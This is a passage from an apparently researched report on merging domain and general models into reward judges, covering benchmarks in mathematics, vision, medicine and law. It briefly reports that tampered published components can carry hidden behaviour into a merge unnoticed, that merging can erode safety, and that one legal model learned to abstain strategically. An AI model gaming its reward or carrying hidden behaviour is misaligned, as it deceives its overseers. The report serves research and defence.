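The quality of a mathematical answer depends mostly on whether it is correct. A model that can solve a problem therefore has much of what it takes to judge solutions, and merging has a fair chance of transferring this to the reward model. Medical knowledge is a smaller part of what it takes to judge medical answers. A model may be able to identify a drug interaction but not to judge whether an answer should have asked about the patient's kidneys first or told her to go to hospital that night.

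Checkable answers also make the method easy to tune and test. Lin and colleagues needed no expert to decide whether a GSM8K answer was correct, and running the program shows whether a solution to the bucket problem is correct. *MedGR²* (2025) notes that reward signals in medicine depend on expensive expert judgment. A developer would therefore need specialists both to choose λ and to check whether the merge had worked.

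*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives some evidence of how well merging works outside mathematics and code. It merged models that had each learned one domain by reinforcement learning, then had the merged model verify answers. When the merged model saw only the final answer, it scored 82.9 on competition mathematics and 88.4 on code, but 59.9 on graduate-level science questions. The science questions may be harder to judge with or without merging. The paper also found that training a model to produce correct answers can make it worse at checking the steps that lead to them. That matters to lawyers, who usually need to know whether both the argument and the conclusion hold.

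Lin and colleagues state the other limits themselves. They used only models with seven billion weights and did not explore medicine, finance or law. They also ran no reinforcement learning, because it is sensitive to its settings and they had limited computing power. This last gap is serious because reward models are mainly used to train policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark they used, reports that the highest-scoring reward model doesn't necessarily produce the best policy, and that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. A merged judge already has to share a base with its domain model, and this finding suggests that the policy should come from the same family too.

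### From text to images

The most informative later test is the follow-up in which Li and colleagues merged text-only reward models with a model that reads images. As in the medical case, a good general judge lacks something essential, and a second model supplies it. Here the missing ability is sight. They repeated the experiment with two text reward models, Tulu-2.5 and Tulu-3. VL-RewardBench tests pairwise accuracy on 1,250 examples, each with a picture, a question and two answers. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs, and the judge had to pick the best of eight answers to each.

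| Judge | VL-RewardBench (Tulu-2.5) | TextVQA (Tulu-2.5) | VL-RewardBench (Tulu-3) | TextVQA (Tulu-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Image model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Cascade | 43.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Task vectors | 57.9 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
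| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| DARE with task vectors | 59.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

On VL-RewardBench, every merged model beat both of its parents, and the best matched GPT-4o, which scored 65.8. The merged judges did use the pictures, and without them the TIES merge with Tulu-3 dropped from 66.0 to 46.8. The largest gains came on questions about hallucination, where the worse answer describes something that isn't in the picture. This is encouraging for medicine, where a judge must also catch confident false statements. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, the merges gained at most seven points over the text reward model, and some scored lower.

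The weighted average, DogeRM's method, did worst of the five merges on this benchmark. It merged two judges that scored below chance into one that scored roughly at chance. The methods that add changes instead of averaging them did better, so DogeRM's results may understate how well merging can work.

The TextVQA results were weaker. With Tulu-3, four of the five merges chose worse answers than a random pick would have. TIES gave the best VL-RewardBench score in the table but, with the same reward model, nearly the worst TextVQA score. A developer who selected a judge by its benchmark accuracy would have ended up with one that made the policy's answers worse. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of image questions, most merges scored within a few points of a random pick.

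Li and colleagues chose λ using 400 labelled pairs, which would also worry anyone planning to do the same with physicians' labels. For the weighted average with Tulu-2.5, accuracy on those pairs ranged from 46.5% to 52.5% across 11 values of λ. With 400 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400)), so the validation set was hardly large enough to distinguish the values. Li and colleagues conclude that a well-curated validation set is important. In medicine, that means more expert hours than the method seems to require.

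Merging failed in a more recent experiment with images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, noticed that training a model on people's preferences between images made it worse at basic visual tasks such as counting objects. They tried to restore that ability by averaging the reward model with the model it had started from. No mixture predicted preferences better than the unmerged reward model, and visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two models' scores. This isn't a direct test of DogeRM, because the second model was the reward model's starting point rather than a specialist with further training. But it does show that averaging can lose an ability that one of the two models has.

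### Routing instead of merging

In 2024, Namgoong and colleagues used a router with five separate specialist judges instead of merging them. This setup averaged 70.0% accuracy across five preference datasets, compared with 69.7% for a single larger model trained on all five. They treat differences under two points as statistically similar, so routing brought no measurable gain in accuracy, but it cut the time for one pass through the training data from 17,392 seconds to 7,355.

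The averages are also of limited use because only three of the five datasets could separate a good judge from a bad one. Every system scored about 50% on one of the other two, a sentence-completion task, and over 99% on the other. None of the five was medical or legal. The single model had also seen all the specialists' preference data, so the specialists had nothing extra to contribute. The hope behind merging is that a medical domain model might know things that appear in no general preference set.

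### Medicine and law

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a merged reward model in medicine or law, at least not in preprints, where such work usually appears first. Researchers have merged medical models for other purposes. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) tests merged models on clinical knowledge and instruction following, but those models answer questions rather than judge answers. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) merges models that search biomedical texts.

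Developers have trained medical and legal reward models on preference data. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) used manual labels to train a generative judge, which then selected pairs for training a second, discriminative one. *GFRIEND* (2025) is closer to DogeRM's aim of saving labels, and built a small set of medical preference pairs from an online consultation dataset to imitate a field where data is scarce. In law, *Mecellem Models* (2026) used pairs of responses to teach a Turkish reward model how much weight to give qualities such as statutory accuracy and citation. *LexReward* (2026) generated its pairs from rubric scores, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) converted existing legal question sets into pairs. Several of these projects found ways to reduce the work of labeling, which weakens the case for using merging to avoid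 it. But *LegalRewardBench* calls training on legal preferences "non-trivial" and recommends adding knowledge and reasoning to strong general models. It did not test whether merging could supply the knowledge.

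## What can go wrong in the merging itself?

A merged judge can be faulty before anyone uses it to train a policy. The weight changes from the general judge and the domain model may interfere with each other, or the domain model may bring in faults of its own. Most of the evidence comes from merged policies, which write answers, rather than merged reward models, which score them. This matters because a badly damaged policy often writes obvious nonsense, while a badly damaged reward model with a scoring head still returns a number for every answer, so the damage is harder to notice.

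### Interference

Merging works badly when the changes that serve one skill cancel or overwrite those that serve another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces this interference to two causes. The first is that fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter. Across eleven fine-tuned models, undoing all but the largest 20% of the changes had little effect on performance. But when models are averaged, a value that doesn't matter to one model dilutes a value that matters a great deal to another. The second cause is that different models may need opposite changes to the same weight, which happens even when only two models are merged.

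Their method is TIES, one of those that Li and colleagues tried on reward models. In full, it has three steps:

1. Trim: in each model, keep only the largest changes (the top 20%, for instance) and reset the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: at each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total decides the direction.
3. Merge: average only the changes that point in that direction, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by a scaling factor and add it to the pre-trained weight.

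Suppose preference training raised a weight by 0.10 and medical training lowered it by 0.08. DogeRM's weighted average with λ = 0.35 gives 0.65 × 0.10 − 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.037, so the merged weight keeps just over a third of the judge's change. If both changes survive trimming, TIES adds them to get +0.02, discards the medical change because it is negative, and keeps the full 0.10 (with a scaling factor of 1). If medical training had lowered the weight by 0.40, TIES would have discarded the judge's change instead. TIES keeps changes in whichever direction has the larger total, which assumes that larger changes matter more.

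TIES helped in Yadav and colleagues' tests. Their separate fine-tuned versions of T5-Large scored 88.8 on average, and merging them by plain averaging cut this to 59.6. TIES reached 74.4 with no labelled data for tuning and 76.9 with some. On the smaller T5-Base, however, untuned TIES did worse than simply adding the changes (69.7 against 73.2), so it may not be the best choice when labels are scarce.

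The assumption failed badly when Yang, Wang and colleagues (*RCP-Merging*, 2026) merged a medical model with one trained to reason at length. The table shows percent accuracy on medical exam questions (MedQA), biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), along with the average over all eight benchmarks in the paper.

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | GSM8K | Average of eight |
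|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.9 | 32.5 | 69.4 | 32.0 |
| Medical model | 53.5 | 51.0 | 81.5 | 40.9 |
| Reasoning model | 30.2 | 38.0 | 86.7 | 51.2 |
| Plain average | 20.2 | 34.0 | 46.4 | 23.0 |
| TIES | 22.5 | 22.5 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| RCP-Merging | 54.1 | 55.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

The plain average and TIES both scored below the base model overall, and both lost all of the medical model's gains on MedQA. GPT-4, used as an evaluator, classed 82.3% of the TIES model's outputs as gibberish. Yang and colleagues argue that large medical changes had overwritten smaller ones that were crucial for reasoning. But the damage depended on the model family. When they repeated the experiment with Llama models and four benchmarks, TIES averaged 50.9, close to the base model's 54.8, while the plain average scored 32.6.

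Their remedy keeps all of the reasoning model's changes and adds only some of the medical model's. For each weight, they use a small set of medical examples to estimate how much worse the medical model would perform without it. They also set a penalty, which is larger if the weight matters for reasoning and if its value differs between the two models. They add the medical change if its estimated benefit exceeds the penalty on most of the examples. (The printed formulas take absolute values of both quantities, which would reject every change, so Yang and colleagues presumably kept the sign of the benefit.) A developer could try protecting a general judge in the same way, using ordinary preference pairs to find the weights that matter for judging, though nobody seems to have tested this.

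*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, signal dilution, which affects models trained with reinforcement learning. This training can leave most of a model's weights almost unchanged. One coding agent differed from its base model in only 3.2% of its weights, compared with 46.2% for a tool-using agent and 54.3% for one trained on long documents. Averaging all three shrinks a change found only in the coding agent to a third of its size, even though the other two agents did not depend on the weight's original value. When Yuan and colleagues shrank such changes to a third, performance on the agent's own tasks fell sharply.

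They therefore average the changes to a weight only if at least two agents changed it, and keep the full change if only one did. This method averaged 64.8 across 12 tests, compared with 60.0 for TIES, and a version that also enlarged the changes unique to one agent averaged 66.6. DogeRM's averaging dilutes changes in the same way. But keeping more of the domain model's changes would also move the features further from those the reward model's head was trained on, so a method that works well for merging policies may not work well for a judge.

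Developers can also reduce interference by adapting the specialists before merging them. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that this improved the average results of all five merging methods tested, on both Llama and Gemma models. The best merges slightly outperformed the specialists they came from. However, the adaptation adds an optimisation step, and part of merging's appeal is that it needs no training.

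The clearest sign of interference in merged reward models comes from an image experiment by Su and colleagues. They tried to restore a reward model's visual understanding by averaging it with its starting model, but this failed. The results were especially poor when the merge was mostly the starting model, even though that model had the visual skills they wanted to recover.

### Loss of safety

A 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

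In a medical merge, the unsafe model may well be the medical one. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese over several turns of conversation, compared two medical models with the general models they came from. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 in the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) suggests that this happens because training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse. It found lower safety in three families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but consistently higher safety in a fourth, UltraMedical. Yang and colleagues used medical models from Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM in their merges.

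A model that rarely refuses might still recognise a dangerous answer, so a less safe medical model won't necessarily make a worse judge. In their own experiment, which comes closer to judging, Choudhary and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, and another to refuse attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers. They then merged the two copies in equal shares, using four different methods.

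Before merging, the grader was right 77.0% of the time. Afterwards, no merged model exceeded 12.9%, and the two that used TIES scored below 1%. Refusal fell only slightly, to between 81% and 85%, compared with the specialist's 88%. A medical judge needs to make graded judgments, and the merged models largely lost that ability.

Random guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%, and even the untrained base model scored only 0.3%. The merged models therefore probably often failed to give a valid grade, perhaps because they refused. A judge with a scoring head can't refuse, so it wouldn't fail in quite this way, but merging could do similar damage to the features beneath the head.

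The two sets of changes were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Ilharco and colleagues had suspected that orthogonality explains why merging causes so little interference, but it didn't prevent interference here. Choudhary and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the difference in size, because refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as grading training had. It had also used about 29 times as many examples. When they cut the refusal data to match the grading data, three of the four merges still graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The fourth, DARE with TIES, rose to 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The difference in size therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. They propose rescaling the two sets of changes to the same size before merging, but they haven't tested this, and they tried only equal shares.

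Merging can weaken safety even when neither model is especially bad. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse, while hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee that the result is at least as safe as the base model, although the paper argues that it inherently is. Merging can also reduce capability. Yang and colleagues' plain average of three models was less capable than any of them.

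Merging can also repair safety. Thakkar (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, added the weight changes from general safety training to medical and financial models. This improved alignment substantially, with little or no loss on tests of the specialist field. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning by averaging a model's weights from before and after it. *AlignMerge* (2025) builds a limit on lost alignment into the merge. It also warns that plain merging produced some borderline answers that a toxicity classifier did not score highly enough to reject, so a simple automatic check may miss the lost alignment.

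These repairs were all made to policies. For merged reward models, there is little evidence beyond the small drops in DogeRM's Safety scores. A cautious developer could repair the medical model before merging it with the judge, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls transferring clinical expertise without losing safety an open challenge.

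### Shifted scores

A merged judge can rank every pair of answers correctly and still cause errors in software that relies on its exact scores. Suppose a general judge gives a safe answer about cold medicine 1.5 and an unsafe one −0.5, and a clinic shows patients only answers that score above 1. If the merged judge gives them 0.9 and −0.1, it still ranks the safe answer higher, but the clinic no longer shows it to patients.

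The gap between the scores has also halved, from 2 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the implied probability that the first answer is better falls from 88% to 73%. If the clinic sends close calls to a physician, the physician will see more of them. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts too far from its starting point. Halving the gaps doubles the weight of this penalty relative to the score differences, unless the training method rescales the scores itself.

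Lin and colleagues did study merged reward models. The gaps they measured changed differently on mathematics and code as λ rose, so a correction worked out on one type of question could be wrong for another. They didn't test how this would affect a threshold.

The usual repair is to divide the gaps by a constant, chosen so that the implied probabilities match how often the judge is right on labelled pairs. If the merged judge is right 88% of the time when the gap is 1, the constant is 0.5, which turns the gap back into 2. Labelled pairs can't restore a pass mark, because they determine only the gap between scores. To restore it, the clinic would also have to pay experts to label individual answers as acceptable or not.

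### Inherited bias and outdated knowledge

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the biases of the models it combines, and leave the effects of those biases for further study. Their LLaMA-2 judge learned from GPT-4's preferences, so any stylistic bias in them could pass into the judge and then into the merged model. Averaging might dilute a bias that only one of the combined models has, but it would not offset one that both share, such as favouring long or confident answers.

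A domain model's knowledge can also go out of date. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, it made this an individual decision and advised people of 60 or over not to start taking aspirin for prevention. In China, the Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021. A domain model trained mostly on older texts may still favour the old rules, and a judge's score has no date or citation to show that it relies on them.

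No published experiment seems to have measured how this affects a merged judge, but the approximation used earlier for the unchanged head can illustrate it. Suppose the general judge scores the current rule 0.6 higher than the old one, while the hybrid of its head and the medical model's layers scores the old rule 1.0 higher. At λ = 0.35, the merged judge scores the current rule higher by 0.65 × 0.6 − 0.35 × 1.0 = 0.04. At λ = 0.40, it scores the old rule higher by 0.04. Both λ values are within Lin and colleagues' recommended range, so a developer who tuned λ for overall accuracy could change which rule the judge favors without noticing.

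Retraining the domain model on newer texts would help, but deleting the old ones would sometimes be a mistake. A dispute over a contract from 2019 may still fall under the old law, so a legal judge model must be able to apply either rule and identify which one governs a case. For rules that change often, it is safer to give the judge model the current text alongside the answer than to rely on its weights. Developers can also write test pairs about rules that have changed, since a general benchmark may contain very few.

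### Components of unknown origin

Anyone can publish a model, and a tampered component can carry hidden behaviour into a merge. Ordinary tests of the component or the finished judge may not reveal it. The survey also notes that the arithmetic used to add safety to a model can remove it. A hospital that downloads a medical model therefore needs to know who made it, which version it is, and what base model and data were used to build it.

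The hospital can easily check where a file came from. If the publisher posts a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, the hospital can compare it with the hash of its own copy. It can also check the claimed ancestry by comparing the model's weights with those of the base model. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the similarity to the base was above 0.9998 in every layer, so a much lower similarity in a supposedly light fine-tune would need explaining. Neither check shows that the publisher's training data were sound.

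Good records of how a model was trained can be hard to find. Lin and colleagues trained their own code model because they couldn't find an open one with detailed information about its training. Training took 12 hours on their hardware, which suggests that a developer with suitable text could do the same for a model of this size at modest cost. The general judge and the base model need the same scrutiny, but few developers could afford to train a base model.

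### Can a faulty part be replaced?

The strongest argument for building a judge from parts is that a developer can replace a faulty part without starting again. Separate training also keeps the skills from competing during training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports that training one model on several kinds of reward at once consistently made it worse at following instructions, so the company trained three specialists from a common starting point and merged them. If one specialist were faulty, the company could in principle retrain that one and repeat the merge.

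The same goes for a merged judge, if the developer has kept the original files. When a guideline changes, the developer can update the medical model, repeat the merge and have a new judge within hours. But the replacement medical model has to be built on the same base model as the general judge. Medical models released a few years from now will probably use newer bases, and switching to one would mean replacing the general judge as well.

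Replacing the file also changes more than the medical part of the judge's behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues examined the 104 attention heads (the units that relate different parts of a text to each other) in their small model. The model they made by plain averaging relied on eight heads that neither parent had needed. It kept many of the heads that the grader depended on, but it could no longer grade. They conclude that averaging reorganises the model's computation, so it may be impossible to identify a medical part at all.

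When two judges' scores are added, replacing the medical judge doesn't change the general judge's scores. In a merge, a new medical model can change any weight, including those the judge uses to assess honesty or tone. The developer would have to choose λ again, reset any thresholds and retest the whole judge, including on non-medical questions. If the outdated guideline was also in the base model or the general judge, replacing the medical model may not remove it.

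## Does legal knowledge make a model a good judge of legal answers?

Even a merge that does no damage is pointless if legal knowledge doesn't help a model judge legal answers. *LegalRewardBench* provides a way to check this because it tests 38 judges, including one trained heavily on Chinese law, on the same Chinese legal questions.

The benchmark has 1,331 preference pairs from 41 kinds of task at five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (putting the events of a case in order), analysis (identifying the disputed issues), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). About 30 models answered the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview applied the rubrics to answers that no fixed rule could score. In each pair, the better answer had to rank in the top half and beat the worse one by at least 10%.

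In one pair, a man had run a clinic without a licence despite three earlier penalties, and the reference sentence is 16 months. The scoring rule deducts a point for each month of error, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86. Another question is about a company that hasn't paid a fine. The better answer gives the statutory surcharge, which is 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the fine. The worse answer states only that the surcharge can't exceed some proportion of the fine, but it is longer and sets out its steps in a numbered list. A judge that hasn't learned the surcharge rule could easily prefer the worse answer.

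Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking the pairs. Discarding the pairs where they disagreed with the automatic label made the labels cleaner, but it also removed disputed cases, where a lawyer would most want a reliable judge. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate accuracy on ordinary legal work. The checks were also not fully independent, because the students were told to rely mainly on the rubric and, for writing tasks, could read Gemini's reasons for its scores. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties.

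### A legal model and its general sibling

The legal model is LegalOne-8B, which has eight billion weights. To build it, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026, *LegalOne*) trained a general base model on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them from legal material such as statutes, judgments and textbooks. They then fine-tuned it on 500,000 examples, many with step-by-step legal reasoning. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on five kinds of legal task, starting with reciting statutes and ending with drafting documents such as indictments.

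The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of LegalOne, Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it gives a verdict. LegalOne ran without thinking, so the Qwen3-8B column without thinking is the closer comparison.

| Level (number of pairs) | LegalOne-8B | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Claude Opus 4.7 |
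|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (306) | 83.50 | 76.47 | 75.49 | 91.83 |
| Understanding (228) | 65.79 | 68.86 | 71.93 | 81.36 |
| Analysis (377) | 80.11 | 79.97 | 82.49 | 87.00 |
| Decision (296) | 73.82 | 76.86 | 76.01 | 87.50 |
| Writing (124) | 54.84 | 70.56 | 71.37 | 82.66 |
| Overall | 74.68 | 75.69 | 76.60 | 86.85 |

Overall, LegalOne was one or two points behind Qwen3-8B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this is close to a tie. The differences within levels are much larger. With thinking turned off, LegalOne was 8 points ahead of Qwen3-8B on knowledge but 16.5 points behind on writing. The writing gap is about 20 pairs, and LegalOne's writing score is not clearly better than guessing.

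LegalOne's lead on knowledge fits its training, which rewarded it for reproducing the exact text of statutes. Statute recitation accounts for 45 of the 306 knowledge pairs. Its writing score is more surprising, because it was also trained to draft legal documents. *LegalRewardBench* concludes that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal answers aren't necessarily related abilities. Length could also be a reason, since the writing questions are on average 27 times as long as the knowledge questions, and the judge has to read two drafts too.

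LegalOne-8B and Qwen3-8B almost certainly share a base. The LegalOne paper calls its starting point Qwen-3-Base. Featherless, a model-hosting site, describes the model as "Qwen3-based" on its *LegalOne 8B* page and gives Qwen3-4B-Base as the origin of the smaller version on its *LegalOne 4B* page. LegalOne-8B therefore presumably started from Qwen3-8B-Base, as Qwen3-8B did. Comparing the two models' weights would settle whether they share a base.

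A shared base makes the comparison fairer, but the models differ in more than legal training. Qwen3-8B went through its developers' general post-training, which LegalOne didn't inherit if it started from the base model. LegalOne may therefore have enough legal knowledge to judge a draft but be worse than Qwen3-8B at following the instructions for judging it. In a composed reward model, the general judge would supply that skill.

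Prompting LegalOne for a verdict is therefore a different test from merging it into a reward model. When prompted, LegalOne had to compare two answers in writing and state its choice in a fixed format, whereas in a merged model the general judge's head would produce the score. The result is evidence against using a legal model as a judge on its own, but it doesn't show whether the model's legal knowledge would help a judge that already works.

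A direct test would be easy to run because both models already exist. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a general judge with a scoring head, from the same model family as LegalOne. It scored 78.14 overall and 77.12 on knowledge, where LegalOne was more than 6 points better. If every knowledge question went to LegalOne and every other question to the Skywork model, the pair would score about 79.6, only 1.5 points more than the Skywork model alone. A merge could gain more if LegalOne's knowledge also helped at the other levels, or lower the score if the merged model also had its weakness on writing. LegalOne could also dominate a merge after its 100 billion tokens of training.

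### General models as legal judges

General models took the first 14 places on *LegalRewardBench*. The paper concludes that strong general models are the most robust legal judges and that reward models trained on general preferences transfer less reliably to law. Size explains part of the difference, since some of the top general models have hundreds of billions of weights, while the reward models have eight billion or fewer.

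Within a model family, general preference training usually helped. The Skywork model scored 78.14 to Qwen3-8B's 75.69, and its Llama-based counterpart scored 70.85 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 67.36. An older Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.02, slightly below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Much of what the general half of a composed reward model learns from ordinary preferences therefore seems to be useful in law.

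Other researchers have compared general judges with lawyers. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three general models each decided whether answers met 341 rubric items. The attorneys matched the majority verdict 83.4% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.644 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The models' kappas ranged from 0.708 to 0.726. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (about 0.60 against 0.59), though Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse.

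Experts had already put much of the necessary knowledge into these rubrics. If a rubric lists a particular exception, a judge can check whether an answer mentions it without prior knowledge of that exception. The same is true of the rubrics in *PLawBench* (2026) and *LexRubric* (2026). *PLawBench* used grades from three legal experts to choose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview over two other general judges. *LexRubric* reports high agreement between three legal experts and Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model. These results support using general judges with an expert's rubric, but provide little evidence of how well those judges perform without one.

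*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives a less favourable result. It tested whether a model judge could replace a human grader by checking whether the model agreed with the other graders about as well as the human did. On 15 model-written solutions, the judge failed this test against all five graders. Its grades still correlated at 0.64 with the average human grade, so it could roughly tell better solutions from worse ones. Fifteen solutions are too few for a firm conclusion, but good agreement on rubric items may not carry over to grading a whole legal argument.

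Legal knowledge may also help. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three general models rate the sentencing factors that another model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B's ratings agreed most closely with those of three legal experts. GPT-4o's agreed less well, possibly because its pre-training data included fewer Chinese legal texts. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, training on more legal text can improve a judge, provided that the judge keeps its general abilities.

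### Training on legal pairs, or supplying the answer

*LegalRewardBench* also tried to train a legal judge. It used questions with reference answers, 33,000 from judicial exams and 6,000 from LegalDelta, a dataset that another group had used successfully to train a legal policy. For each question, it sampled six answers from two models, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and paired the best with the worst. It then trained discriminative and generative judges on these pairs, starting from two general models. For comparison, it prompted the untrained models with and without the benchmark's reference answers. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

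| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |
| Discriminative, 6,000 pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Discriminative, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |

On Qwen3-8B, providing the reference answer raised the score by 6.6 points without any training, twice the gain of the best trained judge. Discriminative training on all 39,000 pairs left the model below its prompted score. On Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative training on only 6,000 pairs raised the score by more than 7 points, which was more than the reference answer did. With the full training set, the discriminative judges built on the two models both scored about 73. This much legal training seems to produce a judge of about that quality, and so to improve a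 weak model but worsen a stronger one.

Training on legal pairs also worked less well than training on general ones. The Skywork model has the same design and comes from the same family as the discriminative Qwen3-8B judge, but it learned from general preferences and scored 5 points higher. This favours starting with a general judge, as DogeRM does. The developers didn't try training a good general judge further on legal pairs, which is the obvious next step.

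The experiment also doesn't show how well a model trained on lawyers' labels would do, because GPT-5.2 produced all the training labels. When GPT-5.2 judged the benchmark's pairs with a reference answer, it was right 88.73% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the training pairs, about one label in nine was wrong, but mistakes should have been rarer because each training pair matched the best answer with the worst.

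Reference answers helped large models as well as small ones. They raised Claude Opus 4.7's overall score from 86.85 to 91.81 and those of the four other models in that comparison by 2.8 to 8.3 points. Qwen3-8B with a reference answer narrowly beat Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times its size, without one. With reference answers, Qwen3-8B also scored 88.42 on knowledge questions, above LegalOne's 83.50. For questions with a known answer, giving a general judge that answer worked better than using a judge trained in law.

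Reference answers helped less with writing, where many drafts can be good. They lowered Qwen3-8B's writing score from 70.56 to 69.01 and those of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 by 3 to 5 points, although three other judges improved. Generative training on the 39,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's writing score to 75.40. That is only about six more pairs judged correctly than with prompting alone, but it suggests that practice at comparing answers may help where no single answer is correct.

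The benchmark probably overstates the value of reference answers, because annotators used the same answers to write the rubrics that determined most of the labels. A judge with the reference answer has therefore seen part of the marking scheme. In practice, a reference answer is available only if someone has already worked out the question, which is usually not the case for a client's new problem. Law exams do have reference solutions, and *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives the solution to three model judges and takes the median of their scores.

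Asking the judge to write its own rubric first did not make up for its missing legal knowledge. GPT-4o gained about a point, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.65 to 71.83. The developers suspect that models write generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and miss the legal issue that decides the question. If so, the missing knowledge has to come from outside the judge, whether from a lawyer, a legal text or a domain model.

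### Do the scores predict better answers?

*LegalRewardBench* tested whether judges that score higher on its benchmark pick better answers. Ten judges each chose the best of four answers from Qwen3-4B to questions from two Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval. The answers scored 51.02 on average without a judge, 54.29 with Claude Opus 4.5 choosing, and 50.94 with the weakest judge, slightly worse than with no judge.

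The judges ranked in almost the same order as on the preference pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the developers used only 50 questions from each benchmark. The best and worst judges are 3.4 points apart, a gap that three or four questions could produce if each were scored as right or wrong. The test is not fully independent of the preference pairs either, because 182 of the 1,331 pairs also come from LawBench tasks.

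As in the mathematics experiments, large differences in pairwise accuracy became smaller when the judges were used to choose answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was 9.3 points ahead of Qwen3-8B on the pairs but only 2.4 points ahead when choosing answers. The ten judges did not include LegalOne or any of the judges trained on legal pairs, so nobody has shown that a legal specialist picks better answers than a general judge.

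### Judging whether the sources support an answer

Lawyers also need to know whether an answer is supported by the documents they have. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tests this with its own benchmark, LRB. The questions cover criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and each comes with ten passages that a search system might have returned.

All the pairs come from 100 questions that experts wrote about a guide to the state's criminal charges. For each question, the researchers built six sets of passages. Three sets contain the passage that supports the answer, along with nine others. The other three exclude both that passage and passages on the same topic. Four open models answered each question with each of its six sets, which produced 2,400 answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer as an attempt, an abstention or unusable text. It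 then labelled the attempts for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the passages.

If the supporting passage is present, an attempted answer beats an abstention. Between two attempts, the more faithful one wins, and then correctness and completeness break ties in that order. If the passage is missing, an abstention beats any attempt. This applies even if the attempt happens to be legally correct, because the passages give the reader no way to confirm it, and an invented legal rule can sound just as convincing as a real one. (Rewarding abstention has its own risk, and the legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to abstain strategically.)

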